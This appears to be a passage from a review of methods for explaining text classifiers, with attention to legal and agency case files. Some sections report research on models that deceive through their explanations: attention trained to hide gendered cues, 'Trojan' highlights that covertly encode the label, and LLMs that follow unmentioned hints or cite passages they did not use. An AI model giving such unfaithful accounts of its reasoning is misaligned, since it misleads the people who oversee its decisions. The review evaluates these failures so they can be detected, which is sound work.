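The last approach replaces words instead of deleting them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes this in its subtitle as *Probing Models with Fluent Counterfactuals, Not Broken Text*. But fluent replacements add content of their own. If "denied" is replaced to give "Her surgery was approved" and the probability falls, the addition of "approved" may have caused the fall as much as the loss of "denied". For an office with a finished classifier, the comparison with random words is the easiest safeguard, and a result that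 holds under both deletion and replacement is more convincing than a result from only one of them.

### The dispute over attention weights

Around 2019, attention heat maps were a popular way to explain neural text classifiers, and researchers disputed in three papers whether they explained anything. In the first, *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on text classification, question answering and sentence comparison. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights for single texts while keeping the rest of each network fixed. They shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same output. They often found such weights.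 They argued that if two very different heat maps fit the same output, neither can be "the" reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network frozen, so no trained network had produced them. They also gave all words equal weight and found that the network did about as well on some of the datasets. Those datasets cannot be used to test attention, since the task does not need it. Next they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions with different attention weights, which worked to a degree. But when they gave the weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context, the original weights helped it more than the alternatives did. The weights a network learns normally therefore do contain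 information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that whether this counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or the only true one.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues then tested whether a developer could deliberately falsify a heat map. They penalised networks during training for putting attention on forbidden words, such as words that reveal gender when the task was to guess occupations from short biographies. The networks learned to put very little attention on these words while still using them, and lost little accuracy. Information from the words could still reach the output through the vectors at neighbouring positions.

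These results are compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments concern networks whose developers were not trying to hide anything, and in those networks the attention weights are a rough clue to which words produced the label. For an agency buying a classifier, Pruthi and colleagues' result means that a heat map highlighting no gendered words is no evidence that the classifier ignores gender. Swapping "he" for "she" in a few hundred files and comparing the labels would be a much better check. The dispute concerned networks with one main attention step. Large language models have many layers of attention, so a heat map of any single layer omits even more.

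### Different methods, different words

DeYoung and colleagues also compared ways of ranking words on the same classifiers and texts. The table shows each method's comprehensiveness, averaged over deleting the highest-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The tasks are labelling film reviews as positive or negative, checking claims against a source, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

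| Words ranked by | Film reviews | Claims | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |

The classifier is the same in each column, so the gaps can only come from the methods ranking different words at the top. On claims, attention did barely better than chance. LIME did much better, but it has an advantage in this test because it chooses its words by deleting words and measuring how the probability changes.

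The methods disagreed more on reports of medical trials. DeYoung and colleagues scored how well each ranking matched the passages that doctors had marked, with 1 being a perfect match. Attention scored 0.506, gradients 0.016, and LIME and random order both 0.014. With scores that far apart, attention can have shared few top words with the other methods. Yet deleting attention's top words did not lower the probability on average (−0.002). This classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.429, so its highlights may not mean much under any method. But the film-review classifier, with an F1 score of 0.970, showed a milder version of the same pattern. Attention matched the human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, so a designer who chose the display that looked most sensible to readers would have chosen the least faithful one.

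There is also evidence that explanation methods agree. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports that its faster method agreed with LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time on four tasks: sentiment, fake news, fake COVID-19 news and signs of depression. Removing the words PLEX selected also lowered accuracy about as much as removing those selected by the other two methods. This is encouraging, though such texts often contain a few strongly charged words that any reasonable method would find. LIME and SHAP also both work by hiding words, so they can make the same mistake. An office that wants to display highlights would do best to run the deletion tests on its own classifier and files, choose the method that scores best there, and name that method on the screen.

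### A highlight that carries the answer

In the select-then-classify design, the predictor receives only the selected words, which seems to make such tests unnecessary. DeYoung and colleagues call these models inherently faithful and did not measure their faithfulness. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg accept this guarantee but argue that it is not enough.

Because the selector has read the whole text, it can encode the label in its choice of words, as with the predictor that only had to count words. It could also use the position of the highlighted words, or the number of commas among them, as a code. Or it could signal one label by leaving out all the evidence for the others, so that the predictor chooses that label by default. Jacovi and Goldberg call the result a Trojan explanation. The highlight contains what the predictor used, but in a form that a reader would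 not think to look for.

To test whether this is possible in real systems, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone, with every word hidden. For news stories with four possible topics, where chance is 25%, the classifier guessed correctly 41.4% and 42.4% of the time for two systems that train selector and predictor together, and 35.4% of the time for FRESH, which trains them separately. For long film reviews, where chance is 50%, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time for one jointly trained system and 54.2% for FRESH. They also tried counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, along with the length of the highlight. These counts predicted the news topic 41.4% of the time when taken from the full story, and between 43.3% and 47.7% when taken from the highlighted words.

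Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used such signals. If reviewers tend to put their complaints in the last paragraph, a selector that marks only relevant text would mark the end of negative reviews, so the position of the marks could predict the label even if the selector did not use position as a signal. The smaller figures for FRESH suggest that separate training reduces the problem.

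In another failure they describe, the marked words look sensible. A film review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and decides on that basis, but it passes "disappointed", the kind of word people mark, to the predictor, which also labels the review negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label, although neither word would be displayed. In a court or agency, this would defeat an appeal, because the claimant would be disputing the marked word instead of the one that decided her case.

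Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the predictor classifies the full text first. The selector then looks for a passage that gets the same label on its own, and the predictor checks that it does. The passage cannot have influenced a decision already made, so it is accurate to present it as supporting evidence. Every highlight has to pass a version of the sufficiency test before it is shown. "Ended my cover" would fail on the Form T-4 complaint, because that classifier does not apply the label without the heading. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the passage includes everything the predictor considered. Many passages in a long file may pass the check, and someone still has to decide which one to show.

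### Words that a language model names

A large language model can list the words behind its own label, which takes far less computation than LIME or SHAP. Those methods need 100 to 1,000 model calls per text, according to Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* They tested the model's own word lists at American Express. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled a review as positive or negative and named the three most important words. The researchers blanked out those words, had the model fill the gaps so that the sentiment would reverse, and asked for a new label.

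With three words, the label changed for 93% of short product reviews, 81% of single sentences from film reviews and 44% of long film reviews. With five words, the figure for long reviews rose to 68%. Three words make up over a quarter of an average product review in this sample but only 1.4% of an average long review, and case files resemble the long reviews. Asking the model to write a reversed version of the review first, to help it find the important words, raised the three-word figure for long reviews only from 44% to 46%.

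The high figure for short reviews is weak evidence, because Tan and colleagues did not repeat the test with random words. A model that can write anything into three gaps in an eleven-word sentence can often reverse the sentence's meaning, wherever the gaps are. Each figure also comes from only 100 reviews. The result for long reviews is more informative, because the rest of the review was enough to keep the label more than half the time. A screen that showed only the three named words would therefore have omitted much of the basis for the label.

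*NeuroFaith* (2025) tests whether the concepts in a model's explanation, rather than individual words, matter to its internal processing. In one example, the model's explanation for a commercial contract clause mentioned obligations after termination, how long the surviving terms last, and the survival of payment duties. Two of the three concepts mattered to the label, so the explanation scored 0.67. This is a single example, but a partly faithful explanation like this one is hard to spot because all three concepts fit the clause.

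### Quotations and citations

Strong models now rarely invent quotations when they are given the source text. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the check against the guidelines, compared with 69.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *GRACE* (2026) ran a similar check on answers about Canadian statutes, and both models it tested produced many more untraceable quotations when they were not given the statute. Researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether a quoted passage influenced the answer.

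Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give answers with citations, cites the passages it used. They took a short statement from an answer, usually two to four words, added it to a passage that had not been its source, and asked the question again. A model that cites what it used should not cite the altered passage for that statement. Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else.

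These rates have no control, and a model might cite the altered passage even without the added words. It is certain to do so if it had already cited the passage for something else and a citation anywhere in the answer counts. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) has since supplied the control. In its version of the test, the model cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and 100% of the time without them. A high rate without a control therefore doesn't show that the added words caused the citation, and the 55% for Command R+ is hard to interpret. Passages that the first answer left uncited don't have this problem, because their rate without the added words is zero by definition.

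On that cleaner test, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% in a set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

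Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. Their rates differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was that one agent did worse on web text, by 3.0 points. The study would probably have missed changes much smaller than seven points. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search.

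The rate of one in seven may overstate the problem. The altered passage does contain the words the researchers added, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan raise this possibility but have not checked individual cases to see how often it applies. The result shows at least that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. In a case file, the same allegation often appears in the complaint, the cover letter and a clerk's summary, so a quotation from one of them is weak evidence about which document affected the label.

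Hiding the cited passages tests more directly whether they produced the answer. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked models that handle text, audio and video to cite a source after each sentence. It then hid either the cited parts or an equal number of parts picked by its own attribution method. For Qwen2.5-Omni on documents, hiding the method's choices had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the cited parts. For another model, MiniCPM-o, hiding the cited parts had the larger effect. Some citations were empty, since 32 of the 120 audio answers that gave a time span repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so an office that adds a request for quotations to a working classifier should measure its accuracy again.

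*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that even experiments like these cannot establish whether a citation is faithful, because faithfulness is not visible in a model's inputs and outputs. The paper traces the decision to cite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a set of components spread over several stages of the network. This requires access to the model's internals, which a court that rents a commercial model does not have, but the court can still remove a source and check whether the output changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) is a design that reports the result of this test separately from whether the answer is right and whether it cites the expected sources, so that a good score on one measure cannot hide a bad score on another.

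### Stated reasons

A model's stated reason for a label may be that something is missing, as in "not urgent, because the complaint gives no date for the operation". Adding a date is an easy way to test that reason. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this kind of test on open models that chose among candidates with short profiles. When the stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not include the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence stating one. As a control, he added an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same profile. He also added both sentences, in separate runs, to the profile of a candidate that did not appear in the model's output.

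In one group of three models choosing among four candidates, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding the unrelated sentence did. When only one of the two sentences had this effect, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). So the stated reasons had some connection with the choice, but the difference was not significant when the same models had six candidates, or when three other models had four. The clearest result was that, with six candidates, the unrelated sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi put it in the profile the model had criticised than in the other profile, an effect that had nothing to do with the stated reasons.

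About 32% of the specific defects that the models named were not defects, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A caseworker can catch this kind of error by reading the file, without access to the model. Rastogi also found that one rule in his software misread which candidate a model had chosen in 17.1% of the responses he could check. If he had not corrected this error, the analysis would have produced six significant results instead of four.

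Other researchers plant a hint that points to a particular answer, see whether the model switches to that answer, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. A case file can contain natural hints, such as a colleague's note reading "probably a billing matter". As *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often followed hidden cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

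Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the working text with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed an open model's answer. The hint was mentioned only in the working text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Classification software usually displays the short reason in the answer, which in this experiment mentioned the hint much less often than the working text did.

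These percentages depend heavily on how a study decides that a text "mentions" a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same material in two ways. A language model judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a pipeline combining keyword rules with another model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two scores differed by 43 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself because reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In one of its examples, a model given a hint reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed, which led it to the hinted answer. The reasoning showed how the model reached that answer. This is a fair point about whether the model used its stated reasoning, but it is less useful to a caseworker, who would see a strange argument for "billing"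 and could not tell that a colleague's note had prompted it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* still offers the best evidence in favour of stated reasons. It found that they help a second model predict the first model's answers. This held for every model tested, and a model's own explanations contained useful information that an outside observer could not have supplied. The finding is consistent with the experiments with hints, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model generally treats denied surgeries and still omit the note that decided one file. To find out whether the note decided it, the office has to remove the note and classify the file again.

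## Comparisons with the reasons lawyers find in the same text

Researchers ask lawyers whether the words that affected a label are a good reason for it, because deleting words from a file shows only whether they affected the label. In one design, a lawyer marks the passages that justify the outcome of a case, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's highlights overlap with those passages. In another, the lawyer rates the highlights themselves. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) asked legal professionals to rate the accuracy of explanations that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method from image recognition) produced for a legal text classifier.

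Both designs measure plausibility, even when the lawyer rates "accuracy", because she cannot see what the classifier used. On the Form T-4 complaint, the highlights would match her marks perfectly and still be unfaithful. But a good match is useful because a caseworker could then give the complainant the highlighted words as a justification.

Most of this research uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier uses the facts of a case to predict whether the Court found a violation of the Convention.

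A common measure of overlap is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers each mark 20 words of a 100-word complaint, and 8 of those words are the same. They agree on these 8 and on the 68 words that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.76. $p_e$ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

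### High test scores, rejected passages

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) ran deletion tests and collected expert ratings on the same classifier. They first had to build a new dataset, because the older ones contained many wrong labels. In the training data that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the Court never examined the merits of the complaint.

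Namazov and colleagues collected cases up to December 2025 and kept those in English with a clear outcome. They found 1,573 cases without a violation and matched them with an equal number from the 15,221 with one. They then trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model pretrained on legal texts, on these cases, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

Two methods extracted the passages. MaRC gives every word a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values until the classifier assigns the same label from the kept words alone, but not from the remaining words, and the kept part is short. Each word's value also spreads to its neighbours, so the method favours continuous stretches of text. ISR scores words in seven ways, including attention, integrated gradients, LIME and a random order. For each case, it keeps the set of passages whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

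The table shows the results for both methods and three of the simpler ones. Namazov and colleagues rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency so that higher is better for both. A sufficiency of 0 means that the passages support the label no better than a blank text, and a comprehensiveness of 1 means that removing them weakens support for the label as much as blanking the whole text.

| Passages chosen by | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 with only the passages | F1 without the passages |
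|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has the best scores in the first two columns, but it chooses its passages by optimising for very similar quantities. ISR's sufficiency is barely above that of random words. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of words and retrained the classifier, attention scored best and ISR beat MaRC. The paper's finding of strong faithfulness therefore depends mainly on MaRC and on the tests closest to what MaRC optimises.

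For the ratings, a lawyer (Expert A) read the facts of ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five on private and family life (Article 8). She knew that the Court had found a violation and extracted the passages that supported this outcome. Another lawyer (Expert B) then read only the passages extracted by Expert A, MaRC or ISR. Expert B judged whether the passages, taken together, supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. Expert B answered no to both questions for ISR's passages in nine of the ten cases, and for MaRC's in seven.

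Many of the automatically selected passages were unreadable. ISR's selection for one Russian housing case included "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28", and Expert B called the whole selection random words. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events. Expert B found Expert A's passages far more sufficient, although they were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 words, word fragments and punctuation marks, against 5,183).

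This is a harsh test for highlights, because a caseworker normally sees them inside the full text, where she can read the rest of a sentence. In an earlier round of the study, four lawyers could consult the surrounding text when they assessed individual passages from five other cases. By majority vote, they found that only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported a violation. However, the guidelines told the lawyers to reject any passage that left out context it needed, so badly cut passages still counted against the methods. Highlighting whole sentences would avoid broken snippets, but it would not help where the method had picked an irrelevant sentence.

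The lawyers in the earlier round needed about an hour per decision, and the expert work cost thousands of euros in all. Namazov and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could replace Expert B, using three open models from 2024 or earlier. The best, Llama 3.1, reached a kappa of 0.40 with Expert B on sufficiency (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71). On whether the passages supported a violation, its best kappa was 0.29, and the interval included zero. The study's 30 documents were too few to establish that a model was reliable, and current models are much stronger than the ones it tested.

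### Facts that the judges cited

The rulings themselves provide a larger set of reasons for comparison. When judges explain a decision, they refer back to numbered paragraphs of the facts, and a program can collect those references. Researchers call the cited paragraphs "silver" rationales because they are less reliable than passages an expert has marked but available for far more cases. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, had them for 2,770 cases.

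Their classifier predicted, for each article of the Convention, whether the applicant had invoked it and whether the Court had found a violation. They scored every paragraph with integrated gradients and with a contrastive method, which looks for what separates the predicted label from one particular alternative. The scores hardly correlated with the judges' references. The correlation coefficients ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and random scores produced coefficients of up to 0.045.

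One of their examples illustrates this weak correlation. In a dispute over access to a child, the classifier correctly predicted that the Court had found no violation of the right to a fair trial. The contrastive method ranked highest a paragraph in which a court dismissed the applicant's request because he had not submitted the required documents. That paragraph supports the label well, and the judges had cited it. The second-ranked paragraph described someone else's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as a point in the applicant's favour. The paragraph that integrated gradients ranked highest also favoured him. A lawyer would call all three paragraphs relevant, but two of them count against the label they are supposed to explain. Staliūnaitė and colleagues doubt that such highlights would help users, and a small user study by Branting and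 colleagues had already found that people did not consider similar highlights useful for predicting outcomes.

The classifier was also weak on this type of label, recognising only about 10% of the cases in which an applicant had invoked an article and lost. Some of the mismatch may therefore have arisen because the classifier had learned little about why claims fail.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also erased legal concepts from the classifier's internal vectors, so that a simple program could no longer detect them. This did not significantly change how well the classifier predicted outcomes, which they take as a sign that it does not depend on legal reasoning. But the program had often detected the concepts poorly even before the erasure, so the vectors may have held little information about them.

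### Cues that no lawyer would mark

If a classifier's highlights differ from a lawyer's marks because the classifier relies on misleading cues, removing those cues should make the two match more closely. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, using the 2019 dataset, which includes the inadmissible cases, and a later one that does not.

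Classifiers had learned an accidental rule from the mislabelled cases in the older dataset. Almost all inadmissible cases opened with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information was in a separate section that the dataset left out. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the predicted label flipped. Paragraph numbers were another cue, because they were generally lower in inadmissible cases. A network trained with the numbers had an F1 score of 81, which fell to 51 on texts without them.

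To find such cues, Santosh and colleagues trained decision trees, simple classifiers that check for one term at a time, and listed the terms the trees relied on. A specialist in the Court's case law sorted these terms into legally relevant and misleading ones. The researchers then retrained the network with extra components that used its internal vectors to predict which misleading words were present, which country was the respondent and how long the text was. The training rewarded the network when these predictions were wrong.

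If the expert had marked eight paragraphs in a case, the match was the share of the network's eight highest-scoring paragraphs that she had also marked. For predicting which articles the Court found violated, the match was 36.7% for random paragraphs, 40.1% for the original network and 46.0% for the retrained network. For predicting whether there was any violation at all, the figures were 28.2%, 29.7% and 34.5%. The expert also rated word-level highlights from 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. Her rating for sufficiency was 0.15 for a network with only the paragraph numbers removed and 0.55 for the fully retrained network.

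So part of the original mismatch reflected a fault in the classifier. The F1 score for predicting any violation stayed between 81 and 82, so a buyer could not have told from an accuracy figure which of the two networks relied on the misleading cues. The researchers found the cues by listing predictive words and changing the text; the comparison with the expert's marks would not have identified them.

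### When two experts mark the same case

More than half of the retrained network's top paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often a second expert would have chosen the same paragraphs. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the same 40 cases, separately for each article the applicant had invoked. This produced RAVE, a dataset of 76 case-article pairs. The experts also predicted the outcome of each pair.

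Their average kappa was 0.24, almost the same as for the two readers of the 100-word complaint above. Individual values ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and only 13 of the 76 pairs were above 0.4. One expert marked 485 words per pair on average and the other 373, in texts of about 2,800 words.

Some of this disagreement came from the task. The experts knew which article was at issue but not which part of it, and Article 6 has many parts. Their average kappa was 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for the other articles. It was 0.09 for subsidiary complaints that the Court's database had omitted and 0.28 for the rest. Longer statements of facts also lowered agreement. Staff in an office with narrow, well-defined categories might therefore agree more than these experts did.

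The experts told the researchers that they might have picked the same facts but drawn different conclusions. Xu and colleagues report that agreement on the passages was higher when the predictions differed, at 0.34 against 0.23. However, their description of how they coded this variable implies the opposite, so the experts' account is more reliable evidence. If it is right, two lawyers can approve of the same highlight and still disagree about the label.

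Xu and colleagues then compared the experts with six classifiers, using integrated gradients to score the words. Agreement between the experts and the classifiers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.09 to 0.12. Classifiers that also read the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better than those that read only the facts, but their highlights did not match the experts' any better.

A classifier whose highlights exactly matched one expert's marks would have scored only 0.24 against the other's, so a low score against a single expert is weak evidence of a problem. But the two experts agreed with each other about twice as well as any classifier agreed with either of them, and ordinary disagreement between experts does not explain that gap. The classifier may have relied on other words, or integrated gradients may have misidentified the words it relied on. Only tests that change the text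 or the classifier can distinguish between these explanations.

Disagreement among lawyers is less of a problem when they rate highlighted passages than when they mark their own. In the earlier round of Namazov and colleagues' study, the lawyers' agreement on whether a given passage supported a violation was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR, using a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. Lawyers seem to find it easier to agree that a passage is useless than to agree on the best passages in a long file. An office that wants to check its highlights against expert opinion would probably learn more by asking several caseworkers to rate them than by computing their overlap with one person's marks.

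### Whether the reason is in the text at all

All these comparisons assume that the facts contain the reason for the outcome. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, tested this by giving the classifier's task to 41 paid final-year students, who read the facts of Article 6 cases and said whether the Court had found a violation. Eleven studied computer science and 30 studied law. Ten of the law students had taken a course on the Convention or worked on Article 6 cases before.

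The students were right 51% of the time. Since 60% of the cases they read ended in a violation, they would have done better by answering "violation" every time. Those who knew the Convention best scored 48%. Accuracy was 50% when students read only the events and 52% when they also read the relevant law, which was not a significant difference. Practicing on eight cases with the verdicts shown improved their results by a small but statistically significant amount, on a measure that allows for the mix of outcomes.

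Mumford and colleagues conclude that descriptions of the facts are not enough to classify verdicts accurately, and suggest adding references to earlier cases. They acknowledge that true experts might do much better than students. Still, if readers cannot infer a verdict from the full description of the facts, a few highlighted sentences from it probably cannot explain the verdict to them.

Yet the classifier that Namazov and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 0.76 on Article 6. The cases and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the text contains signals that the students did not recognise as reasons. For example, the choice and order of facts may hint at the result, because Court staff draft the statement of facts during the proceedings and, as Santosh and colleagues point out, do not finalise it until the judges have decided. A highlight could faithfully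 show that the classifier used such a hint and still give a lawyer nothing to use in an argument.

Other parts of the reason may not be in the facts at all, in which case quoting more of the text would not supply them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of language models' written analyses of the Court's cases, found that the models missed the practical balancing behind its judgments. In a case about Turkish prisons, their analyses did not consider that the Court might accept a restriction because prisons need a workable security system, which the study describes as tacit knowledge. The models also cited too many paragraphs of fact and predicted violations too often.

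Sorting by topic is a different task because the reason for a label is usually in the text, where a highlight can show it. The caseworker who labels the insulin complaint "wrongful termination" doesn't need precedent, because the complainant writes that the insurer ended her cover even though she had paid. Santosh and colleagues treat one of their tasks, predicting which articles an applicant invoked, as similar to topic classification, since facts about government surveillance point to the right to private life regardless of who wins.

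It can also be hard to tell from the highlights which of the two tasks a classifier is doing. The Court finds a violation in most of the cases where applicants invoke certain articles, so a classifier can predict "violation of Article 6" largely by recognising a complaint about a trial. Its highlights would mark facts about the trial that a lawyer would find relevant, but they would explain only why Article 6 came up. This may partly explain why Staliūnaitė and colleagues found relevant paragraphs that did not support the predicted outcome.

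Overlap scores can mislead for topic labels because the text often contains the reason for the label many times. When Santosh and colleagues removed the most predictive words from the task of predicting the invoked articles, their decision trees lost very little accuracy, since many other topical words could serve the same purpose. If a lawyer marks "ended my cover" and the classifier highlights "cancelled my policy" two lines further down, an overlap score counts the highlight as a miss, even though both phrases are good reasons for the label.

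## Experiments on how fast and how accurately people classify

A highlight that leads a caseworker to a useful sentence sooner may help her even if it doesn't reflect the classifier's reasons or a lawyer's. To test this, researchers give people texts with and without highlights, then record how long each decision takes and whether it is correct.

An experiment isolates the effect of how the text is displayed only if both groups see the same label or neither group sees one. Suppose half the caseworkers read the insulin complaint as plain text, and the other half read it with three highlighted phrases and the label "wrongful termination". If the second half finish sooner, the label alone may explain the difference, because they only had to confirm an answer.

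### Highlights of known quality

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) tested highlighting on its own, without showing anyone a label. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing platform answered one question about each text. Some judged whether a research abstract described a study of people aged 60 or over, others judged whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, and a third group judged whether an Amazon review was about a book.

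Most of the highlights came from other workers, who had earlier marked the passages they based their own answers on. Two researchers graded these 2,722 highlights. A "good" highlight contained enough information to decide correctly, and a "suboptimal" one could help, although the text had better passages. A "neutral" highlight gave no information either way. A "bad" one could lead the reader to the wrong answer, for example by marking only "surgery" and "denied" in "Her surgery was not denied." Ramírez and colleagues counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful, and created extra ones where a text lacked either kind.

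In the first experiment, 1,337 workers gave 14,085 answers. One group read plain text. Four groups saw highlights on every text, but the highlights were useful in only 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts, depending on the group. The last group saw earlier workers' highlights merged together, with stronger colour where more workers had marked the same words.

Workers were not significantly more accurate with highlights than with plain text, even when every highlight was useful. On the question about older people, their median accuracy was 0.78 with these highlights and 0.67 with plain text, but the differences between the six groups were not significant. On the other two questions, the medians were the same in both conditions, at 0.67 for technology and 0.94 for books.

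Poor highlights sometimes reduced accuracy. On the book question, the group with 33% useful highlights was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the plain-text group. On the technology question, workers who saw highlights that were all unhelpful did significantly worse than workers who saw only useful ones. The table shows F1 scores for the technology question by the grade of highlight in each text. The score for plain text was 0.717.

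| Share of texts with useful highlights | Bad | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Good highlights raised the score by at most 0.03, while bad ones lowered it by 0.17 to 0.54. The cells contain different abstracts, some of which may have been harder, so the exact gaps mean little, but the losses are so much larger than the gains that the contrast still matters. An office can expect little extra accuracy from improving neutral highlights and has much more to gain from removing misleading ones.

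The benefit of good highlights was speed. With plain text, the median decision took 32.5 seconds on the technology question and 15.6 seconds on the book question. Workers who saw only useful highlights were significantly faster on both, taking 9.5 seconds on the book question. They were not significantly faster on the question about older people, which took 12.8 seconds with plain text. Ramírez and colleagues think readers could answer that question by scanning for phrases such as "aged 60 and older", so highlights saved them less searching.

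On the technology question, the fastest group saw only useless highlights and had a median time of 18.5 seconds. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere in the text. They may also have read less, since they were less accurate than workers who saw only useful highlights. Without accuracy figures, a gain in speed is therefore weak evidence that highlights help. Workers were generally slowest when some highlights were useful but most were not, perhaps because they could neither rely on the highlights nor dismiss them.

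Workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they worked through the task's pages, while workers with plain text showed no such improvement. Caseworkers who use highlights every day might therefore benefit more than people who see them for ten minutes in an experiment, though no worker in this experiment judged more than 18 texts.

### Longer texts and longer shifts

The second experiment made the work more demanding. It used only long abstracts and the technology question, and 83% of the highlighted texts had useful highlights. In one version, each page held six abstracts instead of three, and highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. In the other version, workers had up to twelve pages of three abstracts each, and highlights cut the median time by 34%, from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds. Median accuracy was 0.67 with and without highlights in both versions.

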